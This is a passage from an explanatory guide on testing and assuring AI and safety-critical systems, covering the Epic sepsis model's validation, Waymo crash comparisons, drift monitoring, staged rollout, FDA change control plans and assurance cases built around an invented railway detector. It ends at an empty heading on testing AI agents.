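Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold the study examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. It therefore missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged did not involve sepsis.

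The study also measured how often the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The model did it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training may well improve the scores, but each hospital then has a different model, so a validation at one hospital no longer applies to the others.

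In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) also found that the sepsis model's ranking of patients was close to chance once they excluded scores that came after a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A hospital that tested the model on patients' complete stays would have overestimated how well it worked as an early warning.

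### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is Waymo's own research and the latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates that the company lists. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. According to a summary on the website Human Progress, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 96% below the human benchmark at intersections and 92% below it for crashes with pedestrians.

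The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. The researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and they add injury crashes that were not reported to the police, which a US government study estimates are 32% of all injury crashes.

On its website, Waymo applies the same method to newer data. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77. The benchmark assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on that figure, and that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without the adjustment, the benchmark falls to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate is still 74% lower.

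The choice of streets seems to matter more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the adjustment for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 using unadjusted police records for the whole urban area from 2022 to 2024. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from where each team drew its boundaries and how it weighted the streets inside them.

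Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash reports instead of using the 32% figure, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers.

The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate of reportable crashes is 60% to 75% below the human rate. That makes for a weak objection in Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, which argued that so few crashes cannot support a comparison with millions of human ones. Subjective coding is a more serious worry, because the researchers judged 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes too minor to report. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, however, and it seems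 unlikely that the researchers wrongly dismissed the 139 needed to reach that number.

Other differences between the groups remain. The overall human rate reflects where people drive, while Waymo drove relatively little in Los Angeles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city makes little difference, lowering the benchmark to about 3.8 and the reduction to 67%. Results also varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which reduces injuries regardless of how well the cars drive. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives as well as an attentive person.

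The two analyses are good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers on those streets. They are much weaker evidence about the next software release, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. If the release that drove the last 10 million miles had twice the usual injury rate, the overall figure would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to support a statistical conclusion about deaths. The company uses its crash data as a check after deployment and uses a separate safety case to decide whether to deploy each release.

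A falling failure rate does not replace that decision either. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue against basing safety decisions directly on extrapolations of such trends, since the trends may not continue after the next update.

### Drift

Drift is a change after deployment in the inputs, the environment or the system's behaviour that can make earlier test results unreliable. In the invented train example, track workers might start wearing a different colour, or vibration might slowly loosen the camera mount, even though the detector's software had not changed.

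A change in the operational profile can by itself push a system's miss rate over the limit. Suppose the invented system misses 0.5 people per 1,000 by day and 2.5 per 1,000 at night. If 20% of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.9 per 1,000, within the limit of 1. If the railway adds late trains and the night share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 1.3, even though the day and night rates are the same as in the trials.

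Some drift appears in the inputs before it causes failures. The railway could check whether this month's images differ from the test images in brightness or in the share taken at night. These comparisons are easy to make because they need no test oracle, but a change in the images may be harmless.

### How much one month can show

The invented railway expects only about 200 encounters a year, too few to reveal anything but a disaster. Suppose the supplier instead pools the records of many railways and collects 1,000 encounters a month. At the accepted rate it expects one miss a month, and it decides to investigate whenever a month brings three or more. If misses are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of an investigation is approximately:

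P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The chance is 8% when λ = 1. If the miss rate has doubled, λ is 2 and the chance rises to 32%, so the supplier would overlook a doubled rate in about two months out of three.

A month with three or more misses is weak evidence that the miss rate has changed. Suppose the supplier thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the rate had doubled. The probability of three or more misses in a month is 0.323 if the rate has doubled and 0.080 if it hasn't. After such a month, the chance that the rate has doubled rises to 0.1 × 0.323 / (0.1 × 0.323 + 0.9 × 0.080), or about 31%. After a month with fewer than three misses, it falls only from 10% to about 8%.

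Repeating the check monthly catches a doubled rate within three months 69% of the time, but a system that stays at the accepted rate has a 63% chance of causing at least one needless investigation in a year. Longer periods make the two cases easier to distinguish.

| Period | Encounters | Investigate at | Chance at the accepted rate | Chance if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 3 misses | 8% | 32% |
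| 6 months | 6,000 | 10 misses | 8% | 76% |
| 12 months | 12,000 | 18 misses | 6% | 91% |

The supplier should still keep the monthly check, because a serious problem could otherwise go undetected for a year. A tenfold rise would trigger the check 99.7% of the time. The supplier should also investigate every miss, whatever the count, since a single case may expose a fixable fault.

The calculation assumes that the supplier hears about every miss. If drivers report only half of them, a doubled rate produces one reported miss a month and looks exactly like the accepted rate.

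Measures that change before accidents happen can give an earlier warning. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) discusses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold tied to a particular safety claim. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators track warning signs such as detections made with low confidence. For the invented system, one leading indicator could be the number of seconds between the alarm and the train's arrival. If this varies between encounters with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the average over 1,000 encounters has a standard error of 0.06 seconds, and a fall of 0.3 seconds in the average would be detectable within a month. The supplier would still have to count misses, because there is no warning time to record when the detector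 misses someone.

### Staged release and rollback

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can resolve the remaining uncertainty about a vehicle's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. Staged release makes the problem more manageable by limiting how many people are exposed while there is little evidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a conservative Bayesian method for limiting risk at each stage. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they regard such "confidence bootstrapping" as inevitable.

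Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion gives a rough guide to how long each stage can be. For a 90% chance of completing the next stage without a miss, the stage can be one ninth as long as the railway's clean experience so far. After 2,995 clean encounters, the next stage would be about 330 encounters, and the one after that about 370. Seven such stages would roughly double the total. A supplier with good evidence from development could justify longer stages, but would have to show that evidence to the acceptance authority.

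A staged rollout protects people only if the railway can stop it, so the railway needs a rollback plan that states what result would make it return to the previous version, who may order this, and how long it takes. The railway should rehearse the rollback on a real train, since the old detector may not work with a new camera or with other software updated in the meantime. Rollback also doesn't correct drift in the environment. If snow caused the misses and the old version was worse in snow, the railway would do better to stop using the unit in snow and have drivers slow down.

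### Re-test triggers and expiry dates

The acceptance authority should agree in advance which events put the evidence in doubt. Otherwise the people who want to keep the system running will decide whether each change matters. The triggers below are for the invented system.

| Trigger | Evidence in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the detector | All results that depend on the detector | Replay recorded encounters, then repeat track trials |
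| A new camera or lens | Results from images taken with the old one | Photograph the same scenes with both, then test the whole unit |
| A new line or more night trains | The operational profile | Test the new situations and recalculate the overall miss rate |
| Three misses in a month | The claimed miss rate | Investigate each miss and check the six-month count |
| Two years since the last trials | Everything | Stage a fresh random sample of encounters |

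An expiry date works even when nobody has noticed a change. Two years is arbitrary, and a railway whose lines change quickly should choose a shorter period. Assessors can instead give results less weight as they age, rather than discarding them all at once. Herd and colleagues allow for this with lagging indicators, so that old evidence does not dominate. If the railway halved the weight of its results every year, 3,000 clean encounters would count as 750 after two years and would support a limit of only about 1 miss in 250. No experiment supports that rate of decay, but writing it down forces a discussion about how fast conditions change.

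Herd and colleagues propose a method that raises confidence in a claim while the claim's indicator stays within its threshold, and lowers that confidence immediately when the indicator crosses the threshold. They demonstrated the method on a traffic cone detector in a simulator, which has a record of every cone's position. A train in service has no such record of the people it passes, so the method would be much harder to apply.

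### The FDA's change control plans

A maker of medical devices that use AI may want to retrain its model every few months, but a regulatory review of each new version could take longer than that. To address this, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to authorise predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without a new submission for each.

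The agency's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), calls for a plan with three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

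A plan for the hypothetical detector could allow retraining on more images of snow, provided the camera and purpose stayed the same. The protocol would specify the reserved test data, the lowest acceptable recall for each kind of weather, and what the supplier must tell the railway. If a retrained version failed any criterion, the supplier could not release it under the plan.

Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker generally also needs one to give a device a new purpose or to change the plan itself. An equivalent rule for the railway would require the supplier to obtain new acceptance before selling the detector for trams, or before relaxing the recall limit after a disappointing test.

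With such a plan, the regulator examines the test method in advance but not each result, so a weak criterion affects every later update. Suppose the invented supplier's plan lets recall fall by up to 1 percentage point from one version to the next. Five updates could then lower recall from 95% to 90% while complying with the plan. Comparing every version with the one originally accepted would prevent this.

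### Reusing evidence from an older version

Starting again after every update would waste good evidence, because some changes cannot affect the claim. If the supplier changes only the colour of a status light, and a comparison of the files confirms that the detector, the alarm threshold and the timing are identical, the old trials still count.

Retraining is harder, but the railway can replay its recordings. If it kept the video from 3,000 staged encounters, it could run the new detector on all of them in a day. The replay is accurate up to the point where the old alarm made the driver brake. After that, the video shows the view from a slowing train, and a detector that reacted later would have received different images. The supplier must also have kept these recordings out of the detector's training data. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a 2024 CDAO presentation on lessons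 from US defence programmes, warned testers that they would almost certainly divide data wrongly between training and testing the first time, and should save some for later.

When operating conditions change, the railway cannot replay data it did not record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give old results partial weight. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, partly because the share of adverse scenarios drops from 14% to 9%.

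Winter driving without failures makes a low winter failure rate more credible and, through the link between the seasons, makes a low summer rate somewhat more credible too. In the paper's example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure were worth about 120 in summer. Winter scenarios count for so much less because of the 10% doubt about the link. The worst-case assessor assigns that 10% to the possibility that the car is perfect in winter and unacceptable in summer, and no amount of failure-free winter driving is evidence against that possibility.

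In the invented railway example, the assessor who began with 80% confidence needed 1,731 clean encounters to reach 95%. Under the same assumptions, 1,000 clean encounters from the old conditions would reduce that number to about 1,600.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed in this study and left updates combined with new conditions to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier research that applies similar reasoning to improved vehicles, where the assessor needs grounds for believing the new version is no worse than the old. Engineers may have such grounds for a small correction to ordinary software, but the supplier of a retrained detector would first need tests comparing the two versions, including in conditions the retraining was not meant to affect.

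## Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The invented railway now has plans for a staged trial, scores on reserved images, simulator runs, a proof about the switching logic, sessions with drivers and records from service. Different teams produce these results, and each judges only its own part. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a system can pass every such review and still be dangerous. Penetration testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks that a robot's machinery is reliable, but neither asks whether a manipulated image could make the robot move unsafely. An assurance case joins the results in one argument, which makes such gaps easier to find.

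### The parts of a case

| Part | Purpose | Example from the invented railway |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | States what the authority is asked to accept | Version 1 of the unit is acceptable on three named lines |
| Context | Fixes what the claim's words mean | The operating conditions, the test article, the agreed limits |
| Sub-claim | States one thing that must be true for a higher claim to hold | The unit misses at most 1 person in 1,000 |
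| Inference | Explains why the sub-claims are enough | The sub-claims cover every hazard on the list |
| Evidence | Supports the lowest claims directly | The log of staged encounters |
| Assumption | States something the case takes as true | The train brakes as its own safety case predicts |
| Defeater | Gives a specific reason for doubt | The clock may have recorded late alarms as punctual |

Many engineers draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes its main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller goals, and a solution is an item of evidence. One kind of arrow shows what supports a goal, and another attaches context and assumptions.

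GSN gives the supplier, railway and authority a common picture, but readers must interpret much of it themselves. Suppose the railway supports the goal "people are protected in fog" with two sub-goals, that the detector works in fog and that the unit hands over to the driver. Either would be enough. A reader may reject a good case by thinking both are necessary, or accept a bad one elsewhere by thinking one sub-goal is enough when all are needed. The railway should write next to each strategy whether it needs all the sub-goals or only one.

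### AMLAS for the trained component

GSN does not specify which claims to make about a trained model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method with a ready-made argument pattern for each of its six stages.

1. Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near it.
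2. They turn that requirement into something measurable. The box that the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.
3. They specify what the data must contain, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. They train candidate models, choose one, and record the reasons for their choices.
5. People sufficiently independent of the developers verify the chosen model, using data that the developers have not seen.
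6. Engineers install the model in the system, test it in realistic scenarios, and plan for wrong outputs and broken assumptions.

The second stage is easy to neglect because it requires someone to explain why a box of that size is accurate enough for the car to brake correctly.

AMLAS covers only the component. It assumes that the safety requirements passed down to the component are right, and it leaves engineers to argue that the test equipment represents the equipment in service. It is also meant mainly for models that developers train once on labelled examples, so it does not extend readily to AI agents.

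One of the method's examples shows how easily an inference can rest on an unstated assumption. A pedestrian detector cannot reach its required accuracy of 80% on every frame, so the system uses the majority result from several frames. If the detector is right on 80% of frames and the system uses five, the majority is right 94% of the time when errors are independent, but only about 80% when the detector tends to be right or wrong on all five together. The assurance case therefore needs a further claim about how errors in neighbouring frames are related.

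### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that engineers expose such gaps by making each inference deductive, so that the higher claim must be true if all its sub-claims are. Most assurance cases use weaker inferences, in which the sub-claims only make the higher claim likely. To make such an inference deductive, the writer adds a side claim that needs its own evidence. For example, the writer might argue that a test process is sound because the test oracle and procedure are sound and the testers used the right software. The side claim is that nothing else could have made the process unsound.

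When a railway's assurance case includes a side claim such as "the list of hazards is complete", the railway has to assign someone to support it, and reviewers know where to direct their questions. The doubt remains because nobody can prove that such a list is complete, and a critic could object that the claim only renames the uncertainty.

Assurance 2.0 also changes how engineers judge evidence. They have to ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, in which *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim:

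weight = [P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] / [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

Suppose the invented railway stages 2,995 encounters in daylight and the unit misses nobody. By the earlier formula, a unit that misses 1 person in 10,000 by day has a 74% chance of this result, and a unit just over the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The weight of this result for the claim that the unit meets the limit by day is (0.74 − 0.05) / (0.74 + 0.05), or 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

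Now suppose the supplier uses the same trial in this argument:

- The operating conditions include the night.
- The right version of the unit completed 2,995 encounters within the operating conditions without a miss.
- Therefore the unit misses at most 1 person in 1,000 at night.

Every encounter in the log took place between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., so a unit that could see nothing in the dark would have produced the same log. A busy reviewer might miss this and accept the conclusion, since both premises are true. If a unit that is poor at night is just as likely to pass by day as one that is good at night, the weight is (0.74 − 0.74) / (0.74 + 0.74), or zero. If a good night unit has a 74% chance of passing by day and a poor one has a 60% chance, the weight is still only 0.10. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, and here it would have been enough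 to ask whether a unit that is poor at night could have produced the same log.

AMLAS describes a similar case in which developers assume that an object classifier will operate in good light, and someone later uses it in low light. The developers need to record the assumption and check it in service, for example with a light sensor that returns control to a human driver at dusk. The railway could do the same or repeat the trial at night.

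### Raising and answering defeaters

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of the unit missing someone at night. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence may not support the claim, such as a faulty clock. If the railway confirms a rebutting defeater, it must change the system or the claim, but better evidence may be enough to answer an undercutting one.

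Suppose a reviewer doubts the clock in the invented trial. The railway compares 200 alarm times with a separate video recording and finds no error greater than 0.1 seconds. No alarm in the trial came within 0.5 seconds of the limit, so an error would have to be at least five times the largest in the sample to matter, and the railway can reasonably close the defeater. If some alarms had come within 0.1 seconds of the limit, the railway would have had to check each of those alarms.

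The railway will not be able to answer every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case when engineers have searched thoroughly for doubts, dealt with those that could change the conclusion, and deliberately decided what to do about the rest. Engineers have to judge how small a remaining doubt must be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach to the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day. The study treats a doubt about detection speed as minor so that the exercise can continue, and notes that practitioners have to set their own thresholds. A delay of an hour might be minor, but a delay of a month would refute the claim.

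### The invented train case

The case below is invented, like the railway. It has eleven claims that rest directly on evidence, and each claim has an owner who must keep that evidence up to date.

- Top claim: version 1 of the warning unit is acceptable on the three named lines, with drivers still required to watch the track.
  - Context: the operating conditions, which include the night and require visibility of at least 400 metres; the exact model file, camera, lens, software and alarm threshold of version 1; the limits that the acceptance authority agreed before testing.
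  - Assumption: the train brakes as its own safety case predicts.
  - Inference: all eight claims are necessary. Claims 2 to 7 deal with every hazard on the list, claim 1 supports the list itself, and claim 8 deals with changes after acceptance.
  - Claim 1: the hazard list omits nothing that would change the decision.
    - Evidence: the hazard analysis and the records of two search teams. Owner: the railway's safety engineer.
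    - Expires: when the unit gets a new use or an incident reveals a new hazard.
    - Defeater: both teams may have relied on the same accident reports.
  - Claim 2: the unit misses at most 1 person in 1,000.
    - Inference: claims 2.1 to 2.4 are all necessary, because the trial must succeed and also represent service.
    - Claim 2.1: the unit warned in time in every staged encounter.
      - Evidence: logs and video of 2,995 encounters. Owner: the test manager.
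      - Expires: when the supplier retrains the detector, or after two years.
      - Defeater: the clock may have recorded late alarms as punctual.
    - Claim 2.2: the mix of encounters matches the mix in service.
      - Evidence: a year of incident reports and footage from the three lines. Owner: the railway's operations analyst.
      - Expires: when the timetable changes or a line is added.
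      - Defeater: drivers may report fewer people at night because they see fewer.
    - Claim 2.3: the dummies are at least as hard to detect as people.
      - Evidence: paired images of dummies and volunteers on a closed track with no train moving. Owner: the test manager.
      - Expires: when the supplier retrains the detector.
      - Defeater: the volunteers may all have worn light summer clothes.
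    - Claim 2.4: the units in the cabs match the unit in the trial.
      - Evidence: a comparison of software files and an inspection of cameras. Owner: the supplier's configuration manager.
      - Expires: with every delivery or update.
      - Defeater: the supplier may have compressed the model for mass production.
  - Claim 3: at night, the unit misses at most 1 person in 250.
    - Evidence: at least 748 of the staged encounters, all at night and without a miss. Owner: the test manager.
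    - Expires: when the supplier retrains the detector or the trains get new headlights.
    - Defeater: the test track may have lamps that the real lines lack.
  - Claim 4: the unit gives at most 1 false alarm in 50 hours.
    - Evidence: 150 hours of driving without a false alarm. Owner: the test manager.
    - Expires: when a line is added or the alarm threshold changes.
    - Defeater: the route may have avoided stations, where people stand near the track.
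  - Claim 5: the unit does not fall silent unnoticed.
    - Evidence: staged tests in which no alarm stopped early, and fault tests in which the warning light came on within 5 seconds. Owner: the supplier's systems engineer.
    - Expires: when the electronics or the software change.
    - Defeater: the tests may have cut the power but never frozen the image.
  - Claim 6: the unit hands over safely when visibility is too low.
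    - Evidence: 299 crossings of the visibility limit, the proof of the switching logic and braking tests. Owner: the supplier's systems engineer.
    - Expires: when the switching logic or the trackside markers change.
    - Defeater: dirt on the shared lens may disable the monitor and the detector together.
  - Claim 7: drivers brake in time more often with the unit, and at most 10 percentage points less often when it wrongly stays silent.
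    - Evidence: the simulator trial with 124 drivers. Owner: the railway's human factors specialist.
    - Expires: after a year of regular use, or when driver training changes.
    - Defeater: drivers in the simulator may have been expecting people to appear.
  - Claim 8: the railway will notice if any of these claims stops being true.
    - Evidence: monthly reviews of footage and a rehearsal of switching the unit off across the fleet. Owner: the fleet manager.
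    - Expires: if the railway misses two monthly reviews.
    - Defeater: reviewers may overlook the same people as the detector.

Shared evidence is easier to spot in an assurance case than in a folder of reports. Claims 2.1 and 3 rely on the same trial, track and clock. If the clock is wrong, the evidence for both is unreliable, so claim 3 adds less reassurance than it would with independent evidence.

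### Writing the case before the tests

A railway that writes this list before testing has most of its test plan. Each lowest-level claim needs evidence, and any missing evidence becomes a task with an owner. In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues say more generally that developers can use structured arguments to work out which evidence they need, and reviewers can use them to check that the evidence is complete. Kapusta and colleagues also ask for an assurance plan that sets out how a project will build the case for its top claim.

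The railway can also use the list to decide what to test first. It should start with the dummies (claim 2.3), because if they turn out to be easier to detect than people, the 2,995 staged encounters will not support claim 2. This test needs only volunteers, dummies and a camera for a few days. Testing claim 3 requires night access to the track, which the railway might not otherwise have booked. If 30% of encounters happen at night, a random sample of 2,995 will contain about 900 night encounters, more than the 748 required.

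Some evidence is easy to collect during a trial but impossible to recover afterwards. Because the first draft of the case lists the clock as a defeater, the railway can install a second clock before the first encounter. A team that wrote the case after the trial could check the clock only if the video happened to show the time.

Early drafting also exposes vague wording. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, an analyst first claims that a system "passed N tests". An unreliable system could also pass N tests, given enough attempts. The analyst's revised claim is that the system handled N demands in a row without failure and that nobody observed any other failures. Testers who know before testing that they must support this claim will keep records of failed runs.

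The plan can also shrink. Suppose the supplier offers another 100,000 frames from train runs already recorded. The railway doesn't need them for any claim on the list, because more frames from the same runs add hardly any information, so it can spend the money on the night trial instead.

Where evidence has not yet arrived, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking the gap with an unsupported claim that something is missing. The railway should also keep old drafts, so that the acceptance authority can see whether anyone relaxed a limit after the results came in.

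### Evidence from practice

The loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, shows how a safety case can fail. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009, found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to discover the danger. The people responsible for it widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. They left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly.

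The inquiry also identified what a competent safety case could have found, so it does not show that safety cases are useless. But requiring a document did not make anyone look for reasons why the aircraft might be unsafe. Recording an owner and a defeater for every claim makes that search harder to skip, though an organisation that has already made its decision can fill in those entries carelessly too.

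In a more encouraging example from Sweden, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022) used AMLAS to build a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. They published the software and the case, so outsiders can examine all 34 types of evidence that AMLAS calls for. The case became large even though they severely restricted the operating conditions. They found that evaluating an object detector was less intuitive than expected and required training within the team. Everyone also needed to agree on the trade-offs in the rule for selecting a model.

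The project shows that engineers outside the group that designed AMLAS can apply it. It is weak evidence that the resulting assurance case is right, because the system ran only in a simulator and the people who built the system also judged the evidence sufficient. They warn that using simulated training data particularly limits the value of the negative examples, which are images without pedestrians. A detector could therefore do well in the simulator and still mistake real lamp posts for pedestrians.

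Neither example can show whether organisations that write assurance cases have fewer accidents. That would require comparing similar systems accepted with and without an assurance case, but organisations that choose to write good cases may also be more careful in other ways.

### Confidence as a number

The 95% confidence from the staged trial accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the clock was wrong or the dummies were too easy to detect. Several methods are meant to quantify such doubts also, and to combine them into a figure for the top claim.

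Herd and colleagues assign each claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They also assign numbers to the links between claims. In their example, three items of evidence support a top claim through several steps. Even when the assessors fully believe all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86 and uncertainty is 0.14, because the assessors do not fully trust the links. With more realistic evidence, belief falls to 0.74, disbelief is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.21.

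The best argument for calculating confidence is that it shows where the doubt lies. In the first calculation, all the doubt is in the reasoning, so no amount of testing would raise the figure, even though a team's instinct is usually to run more tests. The calculation also shows how small doubts accumulate. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the eleven claims in the train case may feel comfortable about the whole, but if the claims are independent and the top claim needs all of them, the confidence in all eleven together is 0.95¹¹, or 57%.

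The choice of rule matters as much as the inputs. Averaging the eleven figures would give 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a cautious rule, adding up the doubts, which gives a total doubt of at most 11 × 5% = 55%, so a confidence of at least 45%. A supplier could choose whichever rule gave the answer it wanted.

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the pair altered the inventors' published examples and got implausible results from all 12 methods. They knew of little evidence that any method would give trustworthy answers when used by working safety engineers. The inventors had usually offered an example with a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past projects.

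The newer methods have not removed the problem. Herd and Heinemann used a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, a recall of 95.66%. Their formula turned those counts into a belief of 0.956 in a claim about the model's performance, with an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then added uncertainty by hand to allow for the quality of the dataset, which the counts do not measure. A more basic difficulty is that the formula gives the same belief whatever recall the claim requires. These counts would strongly support a claim that required 90% but refute one that required 99%.

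Treating dependent evidence as independent also distorts the result. Suppose the invented detector finds 98 of 100 people. With the usual settings, the uncertainty is 2 / (100 + 2), or about 0.020. If two teams analyse the same 100 images and an assessor combines their results as independent, the total in the formula becomes 200 people and the uncertainty falls to about 0.010, although there is no new data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often break the assumption of independence, for example by calculating several measures from one dataset. They also cite a study in which the main concern about numerical methods was the extra work, combined with poor guidance on using them.

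Supporters of numerical scores can reply that verbal judgements have the same faults, which are just harder to see. Eleven claims rated "high" also share datasets, and nobody has tested whether experts combine such ratings well. This is a fair defence of using numbers inside the case, but not of letting a single figure decide acceptance, because nobody has shown that systems scoring 90% turn out safer than systems scoring 70%.

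Some of the people who developed Assurance 2.0 take the same position. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a slide deck on the approach, applies numerical measures of doubt only to arguments that assessors already consider sound. Assessors may use these measures to find weak parts, compare cases and examine the remaining risks, but not to make the overall decision. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) likewise argues that no single measurement can capture confidence. The railway could therefore calculate how much each of the eleven doubts contributes, work on the largest, and give the acceptance authority the list of unresolved defeaters instead of a score.

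### Independent review

Hawkins and colleagues say that verification should be more independent the more critical the model is. For a minor function, a separate dataset may be enough. For a critical one, the verifiers may have to work in another team or organisation. Hawkins and colleagues also require a log of how the verifiers kept their data from the developers. An independent reviewer needs enough time and access to disagree, as well as a different employer.

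A project can make disagreement part of the job by asking a second team for a countercase, an argument that the system is unacceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this team has an easier task than the first, because one strong defeater is enough. They suggest that it start from the original case and turn the claims into doubts, because a team that starts from scratch may raise irrelevant objections.

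The reviewers also need to know what happened to earlier doubts. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 requirements for recording such doubts, which are called defeaters. Each card records who raised the doubt and how, which version and component it affects, why it matters, how the team answered it, what risk remains, and what would reopen it. Rejected challenges stay on record too. A card for the clock in the invented example would record that the 0.1-second error came from 200 comparisons and that a new clock would reopen the question.

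Gohar and colleagues have applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested them with users. A supplier could also invent fifty weak defeaters and answer them all, so the number of closed cards shows very little. The reviewer should read the cards whose defeaters could overturn the top claim.

For the train case, the reviewer should be able to open and repeat at least the following.

| Evidence | What the reviewer opens | What the reviewer repeats |
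|---|---|---|
| Test article | The model file, settings and camera details | Compare them with a unit removed from a cab |
| Staged trial | The log and video of every encounter, including excluded ones | Recount the misses from the original times |
| Reserved images | The images, labels and record of who had access | Run the detector again and compare the scores |
| Proof | The exact property and the description of the switching logic | Check the proof with a second tool |
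| Driver trial | The random assignment and each driver's results | Recalculate the difference and its confidence limit |

Checking a small random sample of the records is unlikely to reveal a single scoring error. Suppose one of the 2,995 encounters was a miss and someone scored it as a success. The trial allowed no misses, so correcting this error would overturn the result. A reviewer who examines 300 encounters at random has only a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to examine 95% of the encounters to have a 95% chance. The reviewer should therefore recalculate every result automatically from the original times, and watch the video of every encounter in which the alarm came close to the limit.

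The reviewer then reports the doubts that nobody could resolve to the acceptance authority. In the invented case, one would be that drivers in a simulator expect people to appear. The authority can refuse the unit, ask for a period of limited use, or accept the doubt and record who accepted it and why.

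## Testing AI agents

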